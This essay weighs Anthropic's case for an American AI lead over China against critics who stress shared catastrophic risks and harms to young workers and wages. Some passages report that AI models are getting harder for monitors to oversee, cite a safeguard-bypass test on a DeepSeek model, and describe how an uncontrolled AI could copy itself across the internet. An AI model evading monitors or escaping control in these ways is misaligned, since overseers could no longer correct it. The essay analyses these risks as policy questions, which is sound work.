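Democracies cannot slow down by the full length of their lead, either, because American companies would then be level with China, in the kind of close race that Anthropic says discourages caution. American companies also don't know exactly how far ahead they are. Suppose officials estimate the lead at eight months but think it could be anything from four to twelve. If they are determined never to fall behind, they have to plan as though it were four and keep some of that in reserve.

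A company acting alone can't trade the national lead for caution. Anthropic's six-week delay used up some of its own lead over other American developers, which Amodei considers a large sacrifice because they "are rarely more than a few months apart". If those developers don't slow down too, the frontier keeps moving and America stays as far ahead of China as before. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying earlier, similarly, that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is".

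Somebody therefore has to decide for the whole industry. Amodei would give that decision to a public agency, but Congress hasn't created one, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. Officials who want the largest possible lead would be reluctant to give up any of it for safety. This is a serious gap in the argument, because chip controls can produce a lead without anything obliging companies to use it for safety. Companies could just as well use it to build more powerful models.

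Amodei could reply that slowing down would shrink America's lead less than it seems. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, they will have less to copy when American companies hold back. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues this and adds that companies could delay publishing new capabilities without slowing their internal research as much, though it presents the idea as speculation. Delaying publication also wouldn't reduce the risks of models that companies use internally, which are among the risks Amodei now wants to regulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills meant to do that, all concerned with chips and chipmaking machines.

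### Whether seeking a lead provokes a race

Anthropic's remedy for a dangerously close race is a large lead, but China might try to prevent one. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China, and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

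This risk grows as the strategy succeeds. China has little reason to take such a gamble over a lead of a few months, but it has a strong reason if the lead might become a decisive strategic advantage. A promise to use the lead for safety would do little to reassure Chinese leaders unless they could check how American developers were using it. Amodei is also asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to cut off its access to chips, and Beijing dismissed his September appeal as "fearmongering".

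His best reply is that China was trying to catch up anyway. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 industrial programme and China's state investment fund for chips both began years before the American export controls. That is good evidence that the controls didn't start China's effort, but it doesn't rule out that they have intensified it, or that a much larger American lead would frighten Beijing into something more drastic.

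A similar problem exists among American companies. Anthropic hopes to set off a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low. If companies under the same government struggle to lead without speeding each other up, rival states will find it harder.

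### Is a Chinese lead shown to be a grave danger?

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are preventing, and that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Anthropic has some evidence for the first claim. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these results mostly concern misuse, so they are weak evidence about loss of control. The incident that changed Amodei's mind happened at an American company,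 and he acknowledges milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so it seems generous to say that American companies are preventing the problem.

The military argument has less support. In June Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison illustrates his belief but isn't evidence for it, and three years is much longer than the present gap. America's lead of several months hasn't let it dominate China, so a Chinese lead of the same size presumably wouldn't let China dominate America. Amodei can answer that a few months will matter far more once AI does most AI research. He may be right, but then the danger depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve itself.

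Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model doesn't produce drones unless a country also has the minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers. If AI became powerful enough to make those unimportant, he sees no reason to assume that a government would still control it.

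This last objection is weaker than it looks. Amodei thinks control depends on how carefully developers build AI, so he can consistently fear that China might lose control of its AI if it is careless and use it to dominate if it is careful. But he hasn't shown how large a lead China would need to dominate, and governments need to know that before deciding how much of their own lead they can safely give up.

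### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic would profit from much of what Amodei recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects its models from imitation. Rules based on its existing safety practices would cost it less than they would cost companies that don't yet have such practices. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks before he published Part 2.

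Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them if they hinder the company. Before the share sale, Karpf said that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Part 2 makes it harder to explain the proposals by self-interest alone, because few companies ask for the combination of measures Amodei proposes. He wants an agency that could stop Anthropic from training a model, and he would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also says companies that comply with the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The six-week delay has a commercial cost too, though Anthropic chose its length and can choose not to repeat it.

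Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more practical. Bank supervisors have influence because governments require them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its evaluators in. He says the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn far less than the employees doing similar work beside them, many will eventually apply to join the company, and if investors in Anthropic pay them comparable salaries, they won't be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Amodei's proposed law would make evaluators compulsory, which meets part of the objection, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays them and how soon they may join a company they have inspected.

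## The case that dangers shared by all countries come first

Amodei wants the United States to slow down and stay ahead. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung think that trying to stay ahead is itself dangerous if it becomes a race to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), they argued that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of what they had built. They consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two risks, and want Washington to work on safety, both on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking a race.

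*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing narrowly, as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country therefore avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Trying to sell more chips than China doesn't count, because sales, like GDP, have no endpoint at which one country wins. The paper's objections apply to people who expect a decisive strategic advantage, and much less to Sacks, who would measure success by market share.

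### Losing the race or starting a war

At most one country can win a race to dominate the others, and it might not be the United States. People who favour racing want to go faster for this reason. But if American speed draws China into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, that speed will have raised the chance of a Chinese victory, the outcome the United States most fears.

A preventive attack could start a war. Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company's AI is rapidly improving itself and will soon be able to disable China's nuclear forces. China could wait and end up unable to defend itself against America, or it could attack the data centres while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why it might not attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine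 bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the team this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That is only one person's judgement, but The Cairo Review also warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest makes a conflict over the island more likely.

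Countries could also go to war because neither can tell which is stronger. They can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise. Both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its military systems.

Nuclear weapons make such mistakes more dangerous. A nuclear power feels fairly safe from a first strike as long as some of its submarines and mobile launchers would survive to retaliate. If it suspects that a rival's AI can find them, it has a reason to fire at the first sign of an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders could be just as quick to fire if their fear were mistaken as if it were justified. They seem right, so the danger could arise well before any AI can find a submarine.

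A government that expects only minutes to respond may also let machines make part of the decision. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for nuclear retaliation. Several countries have said they will keep humans in charge, but a weaker nuclear power that was falling behind would have the most reason to automate.

### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues think developers can build AGI faster if they neglect safety. A race therefore rewards them for moving time, staff and computing power from safety to other work. Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Careful developers can't make up for a careless one, because a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

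Racing hurts safety research even if the research budget stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaced it. This partly answers Amodei's point that capable models teach researchers more than weak ones, because researchers also need time to study them. Racing also makes testing much less valuable, since finding out that a model is dangerous is useful only if its developer can risk stopping.

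Better AI wouldn't solve every problem. Alignment research can't keep a dictator from using a well-behaved system or stop a country that loses the AI race from starting a war. Laws and treaties might, but governments can't write them much faster just because AI is advancing faster.

A country might avoid both defeat and war by winning the AI race quickly, but winning can't protect it from loss of control, because building the world's most powerful AI doesn't count as winning if the country can't control it. The damage would also spread beyond that country's borders. An uncontrolled Chinese system could copy itself over the internet and harm Americans, and an American system could harm people in China the same way.

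Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's AI to be safe. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment methods similarly. This may be difficult. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust because each side may reveal secrets.

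A danger to everybody doesn't automatically outrank a danger to one country. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control or dominate. If American leaders consider loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, they will build it. They would decide differently if they thought human extinction was much worse than Chinese domination, or if an agreement with China lowered the 20% chance enough.

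### How speculative is the danger?

Critics reply that all this is speculation. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* uses the phrase "speculative science fiction" for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI race can end with machines in charge. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, isn't necessarily improbable. That is true, but it gives a government no way to estimate how likely loss of control is.

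A better answer to critics who call loss of control speculative is that a decisive strategic advantage is speculative too. Both dangers require AI that could overpower the armed forces of a great power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and anyone who agrees with him can reasonably set both dangers aside for now. But people who fear that China will use superintelligence to dominate the world can't dismiss loss of control merely because it involves superintelligence. The critics' objection works best for people who worry about China for more ordinary reasons, such as trade or surveillance.

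Existing models also provide some evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

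METR had much more access when it examined the risks of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, is worried that AI models are becoming harder to oversee. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning.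 The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved".

None of this shows that a model is about to escape human control. But if the risk is low mainly because today's models aren't capable enough, it will probably rise as they improve, and a race is meant to improve them quickly.

### The Manhattan trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. In a December 2024 paper, Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that if both are true, racing is a grave mistake.

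If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

- China might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then the United States has nobody to race.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but that would be very hard because other countries could observe the enormous data centres and power supplies.
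- China might think it can win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Better security wouldn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make loss of control more likely and more harmful. AI that could defeat any country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve suddenly to give one country a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Sudden progress would leave developers little time to check that their methods of control still worked.

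Even an obedient superintelligence could be a disaster for American democracy. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to stage a coup. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to lead so that authoritarian governments won't dominate, but a rushed and secret project could produce an authoritarian government in the United States.

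Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. People who favour racing tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of that view, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

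Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma instead. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is above one in nine, so a country wouldn't need perfect inspections to justify it.

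These numbers are only illustrations, and the conclusion depends on racing alone being worse than mutual restraint. A government that trusts its engineers and doesn't expect an attack may think racing alone is better, in which case it faces a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think this confidence would be misplaced, but the government will act on its own estimate. Their argument also doesn't apply to much of American policy, because they distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage.

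The best objection is that a close race may be more dangerous than a clear lead. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races in 2022, found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that a close race leaves no room for safety. If a race will happen anyway, this seems to favour Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and use part of it to proceed cautiously.

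Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to care about those rules, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for their argument. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz cites researchers who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

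So a clear lead reduces the pressure to cut corners but gives the rival more reason to attack. With today's models, the pressure to cut corners looks like the more immediate problem, so the objection is fairly strong. The objection gets weaker as AI comes closer to being able to disarm a nuclear power.

### Giving up safety rules for security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments can justify dropping safety rules to beat a rival only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules seriously slow innovation, and racing without them makes the country safer. He rejects all three claims, and his argument doesn't depend entirely on superintelligence.

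He groups the security dangers by when they might arise. In the near term he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which governments can limit with disclosure requirements and legal liability. Later, AI might guide small groups through making a biological weapon, so governments need to test models and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the long run, competition could push countries to deploy AGI that they can't control. A country that drops its rules is exposed to dangers from its own companies' products, and if its rivals do the same, all of them become more vulnerable.

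This argument is most convincing for biological weapons, because a terrorist can misuse an American model whether or not America leads in AI. It is much less convincing for AI regulation in general. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination may have been good, but repealing it wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen. Abiri also goes too far in claiming that only regulation can meaningfully reduce the near-term threats, since companies and security agencies can defend against hackers without new rules.

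If American models are more capable than Chinese ones, American rules that cover them delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, which gives governments time to prepare. This is true even though the rules don't bind other countries, and terrorists will use a downloadable Chinese model if it agrees to help with a pathogen and American models refuse.

One country can also reduce the risk of losing control by holding back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American and a Chinese project each have an independent 10% chance of producing an uncontrollable AI. The chance that at least one does is 19%. If the Americans take more care and cut their own risk to 2%, the combined chance falls to about 12%. However, their caution doesn't lower China's 10%, and it could help China take the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they don't know whether a country should race if it were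 certain that its rival would. They think that such certainty is implausible and that each country can influence what the other does.

### Talking a race into existence

Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that Americans are influencing China in the wrong direction. According to Transformer, he calls the story of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. His argument depends on China not already running such a race, which others dispute. It also depends on Chinese leaders noticing what Americans say and do, and responding by speeding up rather than seeking limits. Americans would then take China's response as proof that they had been right.

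According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, the congressional commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI. There is no evidence that Altman's claim led to the recommendation, but a false belief that a rival has such a programme could help to justify starting one.

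Race framing could do harm even if Beijing never decides to race. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That was only one person's remark, but if race framing does weaken those people, it would make Chinese AI more dangerous to Americans as well.

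Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* also blames rhetoric and lobbying for making the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Chinese leaders can also see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Amadori and colleagues write that the real race to AGI is mainly among those companies. If Washington stopped talking about a race, the companies would still be trying to beat each other, and Beijing would still have to decide how to respond.

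American officials would lose little by toning down their language, even if China is already racing. Relaxing chip controls to look less threatening would be much riskier, and a sales pitch and a conference remark are weak evidence for taking that risk.

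## The case that jobs and inequality come first

People who put jobs and inequality first argue that AI is already keeping some people out of work and moving income towards the owners of AI companies, and that beating China would reverse neither. Their argument doesn't depend on predicting superintelligence. They also think politicians keep using China as a reason to put off dealing with AI's effects on workers. Unions and some economists make this case, as do a few politicians who otherwise agree on little, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont socialist, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican.

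Workers get their share of national income partly because employers need them. If AI makes them less necessary, they will have less power to insist on compensation, which weakens the argument that a country that keeps its lead can compensate them afterwards. Amodei, who wants democracies to lead, shares this worry, and writes that the economy could get stuck in a state of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". The economist Thomas Piketty is less fatalistic. He attributes concentrated wealth to policy, and in an article carried by CT Mirror (2026) he says that politics "can revert quite quickly".

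### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The researchers use records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They first published the study in August 2025, and their latest figures run to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then split them into five groups.

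From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Employers hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and didn't appear where people mostly use it as an assistant.

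Young people's employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused this gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case. When they allow for how many workers in each occupation went to college, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which could be due to chance. They reply that AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for college hides part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

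Government employment records show a similar decline. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) compares industries within each state and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest rates. Hiring also fell immediately after the release, when few employers could have made much use of ChatGPT. Some employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI.

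Unemployment among new graduates hasn't jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when the year's graduates were looking for work. Unemployment was no higher than seasonal patterns would suggest, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young workers without a college degree. There was still no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

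The two results can both be true. If a graduate who hoped to write software works in a warehouse instead, employment is lower in the exposed occupations but unemployment doesn't rise. In the Stanford data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The graduate is still worse off if the warehouse job pays less and offers less chance to learn, but that is a different problem from mass unemployment.

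Denmark allows a more direct test because its statistics office asks firms whether they use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with their own earlier growth. By late 2025 these firms employed about 11% fewer people than that trend implied, relative to similar firms without AI. In the most exposed occupations the shortfall was about 25%. Again, the firms had hired fewer people but had not laid off more.

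The Danish and Stanford studies support each other less than they first seem to, because the Danish losses came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff and the Stanford sample contains few very small firms. Firms that adopt AI may also have been planning to stay small. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the employment decline in AI-exposed industries to firms adopting AI.

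This has barely shown up in total employment. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, reported that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Changes were also small in the year to April 2026, when employment fell by 0.2% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 0.1% in the least exposed, according to Fortune (2026). A Dallas Fed study, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, finds a decline only among younger workers, mainly because fewer people go straight from outside the workforce into a job. It finds that the effect on overall unemployment has been slight so far.

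The latest weak monthly jobs figures are poor evidence about AI's effect on jobs. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

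The claim that AI has already harmed workers is fairly well supported for young people in occupations exposed to AI, but not for the workforce as a whole.

### Wages, profits and wealth

American workers now get a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts this labour share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026. In early 2000 it was 63.9%, according to Popular Information, so for every $100 of output, about $11 that used to go to workers now goes to profits, rent, interest and the like. Over the past year, output per hour grew by 2.1%, while hourly compensation grew by 1.0% after inflation. Rainey reports that hourly wages fell behind inflation in November, rising 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, though wages exclude benefits that the bureau counts as compensation.

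AI can't have caused most of this, because the labour share has been falling for decades. Gulf Daily News cites weaker unions and globalisation among the reasons. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains also mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He credits a decade of automation, capital spending, and a pullback in hiring by companies that had overhired after the pandemic. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) leaves open how much AI will add.

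Studies of AI's effect on pay have reached different results. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found fewer young workers but little change in base pay. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages. An earlier Danish study, described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, matched their answers to official records, and found no effect of AI on earnings or hours.

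Apollo's result looks like the outlier. It shows the largest losses among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which is surprising for a technology used mostly for office work. Low-paid workers also got unusually large raises during the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, so their pay growth might well have slowed even without AI.

The concentration of wealth is easier to see. The richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The gap within the top 1% is also growing, as the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019 while that of the rest has grown 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

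Emmanuel Saez, an economist who studies inequality, told the same reporters as Piketty that the rise at the top came mainly from the stock market boom. AI is part of that boom. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX, which includes his AI business, began trading on the stock market, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). Share prices reflect expected profits, so much of this wealth would disappear if the profits never came. Most of any profits that do come will go to the people who own the shares today.

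### Whether a national lead helps workers

The United States already has the best AI models, and its labour share is the lowest on record. This doesn't show that the lead caused the fall, but it does show that leading doesn't guarantee workers a good deal. Denmark has no frontier developer, yet its small firms cut back on hiring after they adopted AI. A young Dane who can't find an office job is no better off because the model was American rather than Chinese. The harm comes from using AI, and countries use it whether or not they lead in building it.

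Who builds AI matters more for the gains. American factories added 13,000 jobs in November with help from AI investment, Rainey reports, and some of those jobs would go elsewhere if the investment did. A government can also tax companies at home much more easily than companies abroad. If AI produces enormous profits, the US government will be able to spend part of them on American workers, while the Danish government will have trouble collecting any. This is a good reason to want a lead, but it only helps workers if Congress taxes the profits and spends the money on them.

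People who put the rivalry first go further and say that losing the AI industry would eliminate more jobs than AI does. This is doubtful if it means no longer making the best models. Firms in Denmark could buy foreign models, and the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The claim is more convincing if it means falling behind in using AI. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that power will go to the country that puts AI to work most widely, and that China may be years ahead at this. China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. If Chinese factories automate and American ones don't, American workers could still lose their jobs to cheaper Chinese goods.

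The complaint that politicians use China to put off protecting workers is partly right. Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, some of which protect employees and job applicants, and have cited competition with China as a main reason. But hardly anybody claims that wage insurance or income support would let China take the lead in AI. Congress has been slow to provide these for older reasons, such as cost and disagreement about welfare, and would probably be slow even if China had no AI industry.

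### Whether new work will appear

The traditional answer to fears about automation is that machines have always created new work, and Andreessen used this argument when he dismissed the danger to jobs. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, calling the idea that AI reduces jobs "complete nonsense". Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that employment held up and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology, because people adapted by moving to tasks that the machines couldn't do.

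Amodei objects that AI can do the new tasks too. A loom could weave, but it couldn't keep the accounts of the larger textile firm it made possible. An AI system that learns to do an accountant's work might also learn whatever accountants turn to next, faster than they can retrain. He therefore expects larger disruptions than before, and possibly longer-lasting ones.

Economists also reply that even if AI were better at everything, the chips to run it would be limited, so companies would use them where they were most profitable and leave other work to people. This argument is stronger for jobs than for wages. If AI can do an hour of somebody's work for $5, an employer who can get the AI has little reason to pay that person more than $5 an hour. People would still earn more wherever customers prefer a human, as they may in nursing or teaching.

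So far the evidence fits the traditional answer better. If AI could already do whatever work people moved to, experienced workers in exposed occupations should be losing ground, and they aren't. But this is weak evidence about what better models will do. In his own defence of AI, Andreessen argued in 2026 that it hadn't been good enough until December 2025 to do any of the jobs companies were cutting, so they were using it as a scapegoat for layoffs. If he is right, the calm job market of 2023 to 2025 reflects the effects of weak AI and isn't evidence that capable AI would be harmless.

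A shortage of entry-level jobs may also do damage that takes years to appear. Junior staff do routine work while they learn from experienced colleagues. If AI does the routine work, a firm saves money now but has fewer people to promote later. Each firm can hope to hire experienced workers from its competitors instead, but this can't work if every firm relies on it.

### Remedies and what they cost the lead

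Many proposals to help workers would barely affect the race with China. Amodei wants the government to collect better data on displacement, which wouldn't slow AI development. He also supports wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. If a programmer goes from $80,000 to $60,000 and the scheme covers half the loss, it pays $10,000 a year. Wage insurance might even speed up the use of AI, since workers who would lose less income have less reason to resist it. If the demand for labour fell permanently, Amodei would add long-term income support, paid for by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax.

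A tax on AI companies' profits discourages much less development for each dollar it raises than a tax on their spending on computing. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing and earns $120 million from it. A 30% tax on the profit takes $6 million and leaves $14 million, so the project is still worth doing. A 30% tax on the computing takes $30 million and turns the project into a $10 million loss. Taxing profits has drawbacks too, because companies can move them abroad and start-ups may find it harder to raise money. A profits tax also raises more if American companies stay ahead, which gives people who want to redistribute AI's gains a reason to care about the lead.

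Amodei's incentives for employers that avoid layoffs would have a larger drawback, since firms would reorganise around AI more slowly. He accepts this and expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it. More seriously, the incentives miss the people who have suffered most so far, because employers are mainly declining to hire young people. A graduate who has never had a job can't be laid off, has no earlier wage to insure and usually can't claim unemployment benefit. A subsidy for first jobs would fit the evidence better, although some of the money would go to employers who would have hired anyway.

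Limits on automation do conflict with AI leadership, but mostly with leadership in using AI rather than in building models. American dockworkers went on strike in October 2024 over pay and automation. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building another 27, according to Klaassen and McDonald. Keeping people on the cranes would leave American ports further behind but have no effect on American models. The moratorium on new data centres that Sanders called for in December 2025 would affect models, because it would restrict the compute on which the American lead depends. Sanders also wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which would raise the cost of an hour's work by a quarter and give employers more reason to automate.

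Klaassen and McDonald think the conflict is exaggerated. They argue that people in democracies will resist AI unless they trust it, so worker protections and a share of the gains would speed up its use. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But the survey doesn't show that protections create trust, and they attribute much of the gap to decades of rapidly improving living standards in China. Denmark has both generous unemployment benefits and rapid AI adoption, which at least shows that the two can go together.

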